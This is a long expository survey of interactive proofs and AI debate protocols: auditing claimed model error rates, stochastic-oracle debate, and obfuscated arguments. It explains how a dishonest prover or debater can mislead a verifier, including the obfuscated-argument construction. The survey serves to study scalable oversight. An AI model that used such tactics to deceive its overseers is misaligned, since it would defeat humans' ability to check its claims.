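The same trick can reduce how much the verifier reads in other debates, although it makes them longer. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the verifier's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The verifier of a PSPACE debate has a circuit of polynomial size, so it then has to read at most a constant times log n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse, so verifiers that read this few bits can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the machine also gets a polynomial amount of advice, which depends only on the input's length. The advice is needed because the definition allows a different verifier for each input length. A polynomial amount is enough because a verifier that reads so few bits fits into a look-up table of that size.

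For an input of a million bits, they put the number of bits the verifier reads at around 20. That is the minimum for a function that depends on every input bit, because a verifier that reads ℓ bits one after another, choosing each position based on what it has read so far, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions, and it must be able to reach all million. The actual number depends on the size of the verifier's circuit. If that size grows as n², where n is the input length, the formula gives 43 bits. Randomness barely lowers the 20-bit minimum, since a randomised verifier still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

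This is consistent with the 1995 result of Condon and colleagues, whose verifier needed only a constant number of bits. They counted only the bits it read from the debate, not counting what it read of the input, which it could read in full. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later shortened debates of this kind to a practical length, only slightly longer than the original verifier's circuit.

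The 2026 result reduces the verifier's work by having the debaters do more. Alice has to write down every gate, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the verifier's work would stay small if the debaters had realistic limits, the verifier were an opaque language model, or the debate included questions about human values. A person's judgement also involves much more than a gate with two inputs. If the debaters disagree about whether a contract clause is fair, for example, someone has to read the whole clause.

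## Claims about data the verifier can only sample, from 2018

Suppose a company claims that its model answers 30% of users' questions wrongly. Debaters can only dispute the steps of a written-out computation, and no such computation produces this figure, because the questions come from an unknown probability distribution and nobody has a list of all the questions users will ask. To estimate the error rate, one has to collect some questions, run the model on them and grade the answers.

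No sample can show that a rate is exactly 30%, since a rate of 30.0001% would produce almost the same results. Proofs of such claims therefore rely on a weaker form of soundness, which theorists first developed for inputs too long to read in full.

### Rejecting only claims that are far from true

A prover might claim that exactly 300,000 of the million graded answers in a table are wrong when the true number is 300,001. A verifier that reads 1,000 rows cannot reliably detect the error. Sum-check could prove the exact count, but in the last step the verifier needs a value that depends on every row.

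In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier reads a small part of the input and must reject only if the input is far from making the claim true. The distance is the fraction of rows that would have to change to make it true. For a claimed count of 300,000 in a million rows, the distance is one in a million if the true count is 300,001, and 2% if it is 320,000. For distributions, the usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. When the claim is about an error rate, this is the difference between the true rate and the claimed one.

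Honest claims are usually slightly off too, because a company estimates its error rate from a sample. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, therefore use a tolerant definition with two distances, ε_c and a larger ε_f:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is within ε_c of the truth, the honest prover gets it accepted with probability at least 2/3.
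- **Soundness.** If the claim is more than ε_f from the truth, no prover strategy gets it accepted with probability above 1/3.

Let ε_c be half a percentage point and ε_f be 2.5 points. An honest company that claims 30% will usually pass if the true rate is between 29.5% and 30.5%. If the true rate is below 27.5% or above 32.5%, the verifier will usually reject the claim, however the company behaves. If the true rate is 31.5%, the claim is false, but the definition allows the verifier to accept it every time. Repeating the protocol makes the verifier less likely to accept a claim that is far from true, but soundness still doesn't cover errors of up to 2.5 points. The resources the protocol needs depend mainly on the tolerance gap g = ε_f − ε_c, which is two points here.

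### A coin flip hidden in a sample

Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, which they presented at a conference in January 2018, were the first to study such proofs for distributions. One of their protocols resembles the one for graphs that are not isomorphic. A device produces random whole numbers from 1 to n, and the prover claims that it never produces two neighbouring values. If it can produce 6, for example, it can never produce 5 or 7. Each round runs as follows:

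1. The verifier draws a number from the device and flips a coin. On heads it adds 1. It then sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says how the coin landed.
3. The verifier accepts if the prover is right.

If the device produces only even numbers, the prover can tell that 7 must be 6 plus 1. If it produces all numbers equally often, 7 is just as likely to be an unchanged 7, and the prover has to guess. In general, the prover's chance of error is at least half the sum, over all neighbouring pairs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Moving probability equal to that sum to other values would make the claim true, so the sum is at least ε, the distribution's distance from the claim. The verifier therefore catches a false claim with probability at least ε/2 per round. For ε = 10%, 90 samples bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, however large n is.

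Without a prover, the verifier has to keep sampling until it draws two neighbouring numbers. If all n numbers are equally likely, s samples contain about s²/n neighbouring pairs, so for n = 10¹² the verifier needs about a million samples to expect one pair. Chiesa and Gur proved that every method without a prover needs roughly √n samples.

The verifier has to keep both its sample and its coin flip hidden, so Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem that public coins suffice does not hold here. To see why secrecy matters, suppose the prover writes a p-bit proof in advance and the verifier checks it with t samples. A tester without a prover could try all 2ᵖ possible proofs on the same samples, because the samples do not depend on the proof. To keep the error small over all the proofs, it needs about p times as many samples, just as Arthur needed more coin strings when Merlin could choose among 2¹⁰⁰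 messages. So p·t cannot be much smaller than the number of samples a tester needs without a prover. Chiesa and Gur proved a similar limit for public-coin conversations of any length.

### Counting what nobody can list

The claim about neighbouring values suits the hidden coin unusually well. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) covers more common quantities, such as the number of different values a distribution can produce, its entropy (how unpredictable it is) and its distance from uniform. For a distribution over N possible values, estimating any of these without a prover takes on the order of N/log N samples. A two-message private-coin proof needs about √N samples, and no interactive proof can do much better. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) credits Herman with a 2024 public-coin protocol that uses about N^(2/3) samples. For a million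 possible values, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, these formulas give about 72,000 samples without a prover, 10,000 with public coins and 1,000 with private coins.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extended the square-root saving to a much wider class of properties, but only with an argument system, which takes four messages.

The 2022 protocol assumes the prover knows the whole distribution, or a good approximation of it. A company usually has only samples, so it matters how many an honest prover needs. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, showed that for several natural properties, if the verifier uses fewer samples than it would need alone, the honest prover needs about as many as it would take to learn the entire distribution.

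Some claims can be verified with far fewer samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constant number can be enough for claims that two distributions are far apart. The hidden coin helps explain why. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the distributions, draws a sample from it, and asks the prover which distribution the sample came from. If the distance between the distributions is 0.8, the prover's best guess is right 90% of the time, and if it is 0.2, only 60%.

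### Is this the best rule one could have learned?

Machine learning produces another kind of claim about unknown data. Suppose a contractor trains a diagnostic rule for a hospital and says it is close to the best rule of its type. A proof that the contractor ran the training program correctly would not establish this, because the data may have been skewed or training may have stopped at a poor rule.

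Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, named this problem PAC verification, after a standard theory of learning in which the result must be "probably approximately correct". Let L(h) be the error rate of rule h, and L(H) the lowest error rate achievable in a class of rules H. After talking to an honest prover, the verifier should probably end up with a rule for which

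L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε,

where α is 1 or a small constant. With a dishonest prover, the verifier may reject, but it should almost never accept a rule that breaks this bound.

The verifier can easily estimate L(h) by trying the rule on a fresh sample. L(H) is harder to estimate because it depends on what the other rules in the class achieve, and there may be infinitely many of them. Without L(H), the verifier can't tell whether an error rate of 15% is excellent or terrible.

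For some classes, the prover can send evidence that every rule in the class makes many mistakes. Consider rules that diagnose a disease whenever a test score reaches some cut-off. Suppose that 6% of all patients are ill but score below 40, and another 6% are healthy but score 60 or more. A cut-off of 40 or higher misses every patient in the first group, and a lower one misdiagnoses every patient in the second, so no cut-off has an error rate below 6%. The verifier can check both figures with a modest sample. If the contractor's rule has an error rate of 12%, its error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such evidence can always establish a lower bound of at least half the lowest achievable error rate, so this method works with α = 2.

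A single cut-off is as easy to learn as to check. But when the rule has d separate cut-offs, for example one for each of d hospitals, learning them takes a number of samples proportional to d, while checking them takes only about √d. For 10,000 hospitals, √d is 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. The verifier tests whether the errors as a whole are spread as the prover described, which takes far fewer samples than estimating the 2d figures one by one. Allowing a factor of two does not fully explain the saving, because learning a rule within that factor still takes nearly d samples without a prover.

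For other classes, checking a rule takes almost as many samples as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class in which every rule outputs "no" on exactly half of about d² possible inputs, and considered data whose correct output is always "yes". The best rule is therefore the one whose "no" inputs come up least often. To check that a proposed rule is close to the best, the verifier has to learn which inputs are common, which takes a number of samples proportional to d. Learning the class from scratch takes only a logarithmic factor more.

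A prover can also help when it has better access to data than the verifier. For example, a laboratory may be able to run any experiment it likes, while the verifier sees only random results. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a protocol for this setting that works for a broad class that includes decision trees. The verifier asks the prover for many results, including some it can already check against its own random data, and doesn't reveal which ones those are. A prover that makes up too many results will probably get one of those wrong.

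### Auditing an error rate in 2026

The company's claim about its model is simpler, because the auditor doesn't need to know whether a better model exists. Grading often takes the most work, especially when people have to do it. In September 2026, Couteau and colleagues published protocols that count collecting inputs separately from evaluating them, and leave most of the evaluation to the model's owner.

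Suppose that the auditor works alone and wants to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. Hoeffding's bound, applied to errors in both directions, requires

ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²) = 26,491.6,

so 26,492 graded answers. The auditor can then accept the claim of 30% if the estimate is within 1.5 points of it. This separates true rates within half a point of the claim from those more than 2.5 points away, and the chance of a mistake is at most 1%.

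The simplest protocol that Couteau and colleagues describe makes the same distinction with the company's help:

1. The auditor collects m random questions and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs its model on all of them, grades the answers and returns m labels, "right" or "wrong".
3. The auditor rejects if the share of "wrong" labels is more than 1.5 points from 30%.
4. Otherwise, the auditor picks some of the questions at random, runs the model on them and grades the answers itself. It rejects if any label differs from the company's.

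Their formula for the sample size is m = 8 ln(2/δ)/g². With g = 0.02 and δ = 0.005, this gives 119,830 questions. With probability at least 99.5%, the true error rate on a sample of that size is within half a percentage point of the overall rate.

Suppose that the true rate is more than 2.5 points from the claim. Unless the sample is unlucky, its true rate is then more than two points from 30%, but the company's labels must give a rate within 1.5 points of 30% to pass the third step. So at least 0.5% of the labels, or about 600, must be false. Each random check finds a false label with probability at least 0.005, so the probability that all 1,058 checks miss is at most 0.995¹⁰⁵⁸, just under 0.5%. Adding the probability of an unlucky sample keeps the total error within 1%.

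The auditor thus grades 1,058 answers instead of 26,492, about 25 times fewer. The company has to grade all 119,830, about 4.5 times as many as an auditor working alone. It must also send the labels before it learns which ones the auditor will check, and it must not change the model after seeing the questions. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives:

| Precision at 99% confidence | Auditor alone | Company's labels | Auditor's checks |
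| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,060 | 4,794 | 210 |
| 1 point | 26,492 | 119,830 | 1,058 |
| 0.1 points | 2,649,159 | 11,982,930 | 10,594 |

To become ten times as precise, an auditor working alone needs a hundred times as many labels, but an auditor with a prover needs only ten times as many. Couteau and colleagues proved that these growth rates are the best possible. Their more elaborate protocol reduces how much the company has to send as the gap shrinks, but not the number of labels.

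The auditor still has to collect all 119,830 questions. Couteau and colleagues proved that, for error rates well away from 0% and 100%, the number of samples must grow with 1/g², whatever the prover does. A dishonest company can send the same messages that an honest company with a 30% error rate would send, so only the auditor's own samples can reveal the difference. Testing a claimed error rate near zero takes far fewer samples. An auditor with no prover needs 228 graded answers to reject, with 99% confidence, a claim that a model never errs when its true error rate is above 2%, because the auditor can reject at the first error.

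### Generated questions and graders who disagree

If a public program generates the questions from random numbers, the auditor needs to generate only the questions it checks. A lottery drawn after the company has fixed its model can supply the random numbers. The company then grades one set of answers, and any number of auditors can check its labels.

The result applies only to generated questions. If their distribution is within total variation distance τ of the real one, the error rate on real questions differs by at most τ, but the protocol does not establish τ. The bound is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a fraction β of the generated data, Couteau and colleagues bound the difference in error rate by 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 1% and β = 5%, this bound is 50 percentage points.

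Spot checks also assume that the company and the auditor would grade the same answer the same way, which may not hold when people judge whether an answer is harmful. If their graders disagree on a fraction ρ of answers, the auditor's error rate can differ from the company's by up to ρ in either direction, which reduces the usable gap from g to g − 2ρ. In the worked example, ρ has to be below 1%. With a gap of ten points, 1% disagreement leaves a usable gap of eight points. Couteau and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no labels no protocol works when 2ρ exceeds g, however many samples and labels the parties use.

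Their protocol applies the halving protocol to the number of wrong answers in the sample. Each run ends at one randomly chosen answer, which the auditor grades. If the company's total differs from the total the auditor's graders would give by 2% of the sample size, each run produces a mismatch with probability at least 2%. The auditor accepts if the share of mismatches is at most g/2, which allows for honest disagreement. Random halving finds errors often enough to be useful here because soundness covers only claims that are false by a wide margin, whereas a single changed answer could make the parity claim false. Chen and colleagues also used proofs of proximity in 2026, to check transcripts of computations that consult an oracle.

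Both graders in this model are fixed functions, so each always gives the same label to the same answer. A stochastic oracle can give the same answer different labels, so two honest labels from random readers may often differ. An auditor that rejected at the first mismatch would reject almost every honest company. A protocol for such readers therefore has to compare probabilities instead of single answers, for instance by estimating a disputed probability from many samples.

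## Debate before a stochastic oracle, from 2023

In November 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind published a debate protocol for readers who disagree, in which the prover states probabilities instead of single answers. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list four challenges for the 2018 theory of debate: human judgement is noisy, human judgement is expensive, real debaters have limited computing power, and lying should be harder than refuting a lie. Their protocols are doubly efficient, meaning the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, but the guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

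### Judgement as a random draw

The protocol treats human judgement as a stochastic oracle, with each answer coming from a person picked at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that companies that train language models on human ratings already do something similar, because they treat a rater's preference between two outputs as a draw from a probability distribution.

The provers and the verifier can all query this oracle. A person answers the verifier's queries, whereas a prover is a model that uses what it learned in training to predict what people would say. The prover may misreport this prediction. The amount of human labour needed for training therefore depends only on the verifier's queries.

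After training, the two models still debate, but no person takes part. The user accepts the first model's answer unless the second model objects.

### One wrong step in a transcript

Suppose for now that every question has one fixed answer. A procedure M takes T steps, some of which query the oracle, and Alice claims that M outputs yes. The 2023 protocol for this case works like the circuit protocol described earlier, with steps in place of gates. Alice writes out the whole transcript, including a predicted answer to each oracle query. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, so it asks a reader at most one question, even if M takes 10,000 steps. Bob can find any wrong step by running M himself, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

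*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that explains the paper less formally, uses the example of Robert Moses to show why such an opponent is useful. Moses drafted New York State laws in which a few phrases gave him great personal power, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. An equally skilled lawyer on the other side could have pointed out those phrases.

Both provers need time of order T log T, slightly more than running M takes. The verifier needs time of order ℓ log T, where ℓ is the length of an oracle query. The verifier reads only a few entries, so the protocol counts as debate with cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, based on repeated halving, in which the verifier reads about log T descriptions of M's memory and needs time of order S log T, where S is the size of the memory. The best comparable single-prover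 protocol, by Reingold and colleagues, needs time proportional to S², and it fails when M consults a black box.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose readers disagree, and 75% of them would say that a study has a clear methodological flaw. If an honest Alice predicts this split and writes down one answer drawn at random from it, a freshly chosen reader will contradict her with probability 3/8. If the verifier instead accepts any answer that some readers would give, Alice can pick a convenient answer at every step, which is the weakness that Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018.

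Alice could instead write down the probability of a yes, and the verifier can test it by asking many readers. But a sample only estimates a probability, so the verifier has to tolerate small errors, which lets Alice make one at every step.

Take a contract with 10,000 passages and a procedure that asks one random reader about each. It outputs yes if any of them reports a misplaced comma. Suppose the contract is perfect and no reader would ever report one. Alice claims that each passage has a probability of 0.0001 of drawing a complaint. By her figures the procedure outputs yes with probability

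1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

although the true probability is 0. To reject her figure for a single passage with 99% confidence, the verifier would need about 46,000 readers. Running the whole procedure takes only 10,000. In general, errors of order 1/T at each of T steps can change the final probability by a constant amount.

### How much the output can move

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the procedures to which their theorem applies. For an oracle O and a question z, let P[O(z) = 1] be the probability of a yes. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′,

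max over x of |P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

If K is 5 and no answer probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than five points.

K never has to be much larger than T. If each probability shifts by at most δ, one can match up a run on the old oracle with a run on the new one so that they part ways at any given step with probability at most δ. They then differ somewhere with probability at most Tδ. Many procedures have a far smaller K:

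| Procedure that combines T answers | K for T = 10,001 | K for T = 1,000,001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity, when all readers agree on every question | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Majority, when each answer is yes about 50% of the time | about 80 | about 800 |
| Majority, when each answer is yes about 70% of the time | about 4.7 | about 5 |

Parity is the worst case. If 101 answers are all certain to be no, the number of yeses is zero, which is even. If each answer instead has a 1% chance of being yes, the number of yeses is odd 43% of the time. When readers disagree substantially, the parity of many answers is close to a coin toss, so the procedure no longer decides anything.

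For a majority near 50%, K is about 0.8√T. With 10,001 answers, the share of yeses typically differs from its expected value by half a percentage point, so raising every probability from 50% to 50.5% raises the chance of a yes majority from 50% to 84%. If the probabilities are 70%, they have to fall by about 20 points before the majority changes. The output then drops from almost 1 to almost 0, so the change in output divided by the change in probability is about 1/0.2 = 5, and adding readers does not increase this ratio.

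Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the restriction excludes little of value. A few mistaken answers barely change a survey's average, but a single one can change the parity of its answers, and they consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, reach a similar conclusion for fixed answers. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one false entry can overturn the majority, so Bob has to check all 50. If she says that 66 do but most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of her 66 entries are false, and Bob finds one with probability above 1/4 by checking a single entry at random.

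This defence doesn't cover every case. The motivating example in the 2023 paper is a contract in which every passage has to be right, which is a sensible requirement. If one reader judges each of 10,000 passages and almost everyone approves of each, K is about 10,000. If at least 70% of readers approve of each good passage, the designer can lower K by having M take the majority of 691 readers per passage instead of asking one. Even if every approval rate fell to 60%, a given passage would fail with probability below one in a million, and at least one of the 10,000 would fail with probability below 1%. Only shifts of more than ten percentage points can then change the output much, so K is at most about 10. The procedure now contains 6.9 million judgements, but the provers predict nearly all of them.

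### The protocol, message by message

Alice claims that P[M(x) = 1] ≥ 2/3, and Bob disputes it. All parties know K, and d stands for 150K, rounded up. The debaters then build a transcript one entry at a time:

1. Alice states p̂, which she says is the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part.
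3. The next entry is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and challenge p̂.

If Bob never does, the verifier outputs the last entry, which is M's answer. If he challenges a probability, the verifier puts the question to

r = 192d² ln 100

randomly chosen readers. It rejects Alice's claim if the share who say yes differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise accepts it. If the disputed step is an ordinary calculation, the verifier just does the calculation.

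The second step is a joint coin flip, in which each debater supplies a number and the result is the fractional part of their sum. If the numbers are 0.83 and 0.77, the sum is 1.60 and the result is 0.60. The result is uniformly random as long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random and the other picks without seeing it. A debater that saw the other's number first could choose its own to get any result, so separate copies of the models supply the numbers. Alice therefore cannot control how an entry turns out. She can cheat only by misstating a probability, which the verifier can test.

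Suppose M puts one question to three random raters and outputs the majority answer, and that each rater says yes with probability 0.25. The true probability of a yes majority is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156,

so Alice's claim is false. If she states 0.75 each time and Bob lets it pass, the probability rises to 0.844. With a coin result of 0.60, for instance, her figure makes the first entry a yes, while the true figure would have made it a no. An honest Bob challenges her at the first step. About 25% of the readers say yes, and the verifier rejects the claim.

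A dishonest Bob gains nothing by challenging a truthful Alice, because the readers will almost certainly confirm her figure. Waiting for a coin flip that goes against him doesn't help either, because a challenge tests only the probability Alice stated, and the result of the flip doesn't make that probability wrong.

### Why the honest side wins

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any K-Lipschitz procedure that decides a problem, this protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The verifier makes on the order of K² queries and runs in total time of order K² + ℓ log T. Each honest prover needs time of order K²T log T. The completeness and soundness guarantees hold however much computing power the dishonest prover has.

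The proof shows that a debate with no successful challenge amounts to an ordinary run of M on a slightly altered oracle. It works backwards from the last step, after which the verifier outputs the final entry, as M would. One step earlier, the joint coin produces a 1 with probability exactly p̂, just as if the readers' true probability of a yes were p̂. The oracle's true probability at that question can therefore be replaced with p̂, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. Repeating the replacement back to the first step gives an oracle O′ that reproduces the whole debate. If each of Alice's figures was off by less than 1/d, the Lipschitz condition limits the resulting change in M's output to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

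Take a true claim first. An honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/(8d) by sampling her own predictions of the readers. She takes enough samples that all T estimates are this accurate with probability at least 49/50. If Bob challenges one of them, the verifier's sample is also accurate to within 1/(8d) with probability at least 49/50, so the two figures differ by less than the tolerance of 1/(4d). A challenge therefore leads to acceptance at least 49 times in 50. The proof allows for this by comparing the debate with a version of M that turns a yes into a no one time in 50. Altogether, the verifier accepts with probability at least

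(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² = 0.634.

For a false claim, an honest Bob makes his own estimates and challenges any figure that differs from his by 1/(2d) or more. What happens next depends on the size of Alice's error:

- If it is at least 3/(4d), Bob almost certainly challenges it, and the verifier almost certainly rejects.
- If it is below 3/(8d), Bob almost never challenges it, but the error is small enough for the altered oracle to absorb.
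- If it lies between the two, Bob may or may not challenge it. The verifier will probably reject if he does, and if he doesn't, the error is still below 1/d.

Alice's lies are therefore either likely to lose her the debate or too small to help her much. The proof starts with the original 1/3 and adds 1/150 for small lies, 1/25 for large lies that survive, and 1/50 for Bob's mistaken challenges, for a total of 2/5.

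In the example with three raters, the chance of a yes majority changes at a rate of 6p(1 − p) as the raters' common probability p changes. This rate is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5, so K = 1.5 and d = 225. If Alice overstates every probability by 1/225, the chance of a yes majority rises only from 0.156 to 0.161.

### What "constant" means

The same example shows how expensive a challenge can be. With d = 225, the verifier's tolerance is 1/900, about a tenth of a percentage point. The number of samples is

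192 × 225² × ln 100 ≈ 44.8 million.

Running the procedure 83 times without a prover would take 249 answers. The paper suggests training a model on an entire contract while showing a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences. The disputed passage is short, but under the published constants it would need about 45 million separate readings.

"Constant" here means that the number of queries does not grow with T when K is fixed. The formula gives about 20 million times K². For a majority near 50%, K² is proportional to T, so a challenge always takes more work than running the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem reduces the work when K grows more slowly than √T, and that the most interesting case is a fixed K.

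Even with a fixed K, debate needs fewer answers in the worst case than a verifier working alone only if M contains more than about 125 million judgements. This estimate assumes K = 1.5 and a target error of 1%. A single run of M gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, compared with the 3/5 guaranteed for a single debate. By Hoeffding's bound, a verifier working alone can reach the target error with 83 runs, or 83T answers if every step is a judgement. By the same bound, debate takes 231 repetitions, each with up to 44.8 million answers.

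These constants are far from optimal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a general bound on sampling error, and Hoeffding's bound gives the same confidence with a sixth of the samples. The choice of d matters more. The proof uses K only to ensure that shifts smaller than 1/d move the output by no more than 1/150. For a majority of a million answers that are each yes 70% of the time, shifts of 14 percentage points have no noticeable effect on the output, so d = 7 would be enough. A challenge would then take about 43,000 samples, compared with nearly 500 million under the general formula for K = 5.

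A verifier could determine a plain majority without debate by judging a few dozen randomly chosen items itself. Debate is useful for long procedures in which later questions depend on earlier answers, so no small random sample reveals the result. Whether debate saves human effort on such a procedure depends on how large a shift in the answers the procedure can withstand, which the designer would have to work out in advance.

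### A plan from the prover

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the review of research on caffeine and learning mentioned earlier. Under the researcher's plan, the model excludes studies with clear methodological flaws and keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. It then combines the results statistically and measures how much the studies differ.

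Alice carries out the plan and lists her evidence as she goes. Suppose she leaves out a study and says a reader would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, the verifier asks human raters about that one study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, even though about a quarter of the raters disagree with her decision.

In a second version, the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, and Alice must also write the plan. She starts by sending a witness, which consists of the plan and a justification of each part. M now first checks that every part of the justification is clearly correct, and then carries out the plan. The debate proceeds as before, with the witness as an extra input.

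The theorem also extends to problems in MA with an oracle. In MA, Merlin sends a proof and Arthur checks it with coin flips. Completeness and soundness stay the same, as does the number of queries up to a constant factor. For a false claim, M must output yes with probability below 1/3 for every possible witness, including the most misleading plan Alice could write. For a true claim, the theorem's measure of the honest prover's work excludes finding a witness. A good plan may be very hard to find, and a true claim can fail because Alice didn't find one.

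### A proof checked by computer

Irving also wrote the main theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to the notes to the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of oracle queries each party makes. It leaves out memory use and all computing time other than queries. It also assumes a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, required only for the input under discussion instead of for all inputs at once, so the theorem is slightly stronger.

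Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, described the result as a fairly simple theorem and a "baby step" towards later results. The protocol is short in code. At each step Alice gives a probability, which Bob accepts or rejects. If he accepts it, the program draws the next bit itself, so the debaters don't have to flip a coin together. If he rejects it, the verifier decides and the debate ends. The constants in the code differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal version.

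A mathematician in the same online forum asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving replied that they are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. The announcement gave soundness as the probability of rejecting a false claim, so its 3/5 is equivalent to the paper's 2/5, which is the probability of accepting one.

The Lean proof confirms that the theorem follows from its definitions, but it doesn't show that people and AI models fit those definitions.

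### Judges, predictions and transcripts

The theorem treats every answer as an independent draw, but real reviewers are often consistently strict or lenient. Suppose 70% of reviewers would find a flaw in every one of 101 studies and the other 30% would find none. If a new reviewer judges each study, a majority of the studies will almost certainly count as flawed. If one reviewer judges them all, this happens with probability 70%. The protocol verifies the claim for the case where each study gets a new reviewer, which may not be how an actual review would be done.

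Challenges can also require fewer answers when the pool of readers is limited. If only 1,000 people are qualified to judge a study and each would always give the same answer, the verifier can learn the exact share by asking each of them once, instead of collecting 45 million answers. But if one person's answers vary from day to day, asking again may not produce an independent answer, because people remember what they said.

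Honest provers have to predict the readers extremely well. In the example with three raters, Alice's estimates must be within 1/1,800 of the true probability, or about 0.06 percentage points. If her honest prediction is two points off, Bob can challenge it and will probably win, even though her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the model may overstate the power of AI systems here, and they ask whether provers with only approximately correct predictions would suffice. A tolerance suited to the procedure would help, since with d = 7 it would allow an error of up to 1.8 points.

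Random variation is also the only kind of error the model covers. If most readers make the same mistake about a question, the verifier will confirm the mistaken probability. The slides list such bias as future work.

Finally, the honest provers have to produce a complete transcript whose every step a person could judge. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, describe the problems this protocol can handle as a limited class. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning cannot be broken down into such steps. It replies that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and that, on a widely held assumption, any computation can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A human-checkable version should therefore exist, but it can still be far too long to be practical. If a model reaches its answer in 100,000 steps that only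 it can follow, and the human-checkable version needs the square of that number, the debaters would have to write out ten billion steps.

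## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find, 2020 to 2026

Two debaters could avoid writing out ten billion steps by expanding only the parts of an argument they disagree about. In recursive debate, Alice supports her answer with a few sub-claims, Bob picks one that he says is false, and Alice breaks that one down further. They continue until a person can judge what is left. The halving protocol with two provers is the simplest case. If Bob picks a sub-claim that is true, Alice can win by defending it honestly, even if her main claim is false.

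In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often leave Bob with no good way to choose by making what they called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has a false step that neither debater can find with reasonable effort, even when both know it exists.

### A factor that nobody can find

Their simplest example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Dividing 2ˣ⁻¹ by an odd prime x always leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Anyone can find those by trial, but no one knows a practical way to factor RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes.

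Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it had factors, the smaller one would be below the square root. She names a number X and makes two sub-claims: there is no factor below X, and there is none between X and the square root. Bob knows that one of these is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the choice about a thousand times and factor the number. If he guesses, his chance of picking the false sub-claim in each of 20 rounds is below one in a million.

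Bob can present his own proof that the number is not prime, but Alice can reply that his proof contains a mistake she can't locate. The judge sees two long arguments, each of which the other side says contains a mistake, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn that arguments about factors are suspect. They worried more about arguments that give the judge no such reason for suspicion.

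One construction uses only logic. Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. A variant splits each claim into two more without adding a second false one. After 20 levels there are about a million statements, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them.

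Barnes and Christiano also had people debate physics problems, including one about icebergs, and found that they could build arguments of this kind for every problem they had studied. The honest arguments looked similar, and some had around 30 sub-claims when less than half of the argument had been expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single sub-claim to favour the honest side.

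The theorems that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA, where the prover writes out the whole proof. They described two kinds of argument that remain safe. One is small enough for a random search to find a flaw. The other, which the later protocols build on, is robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong.

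### Two oracles and a lost saving

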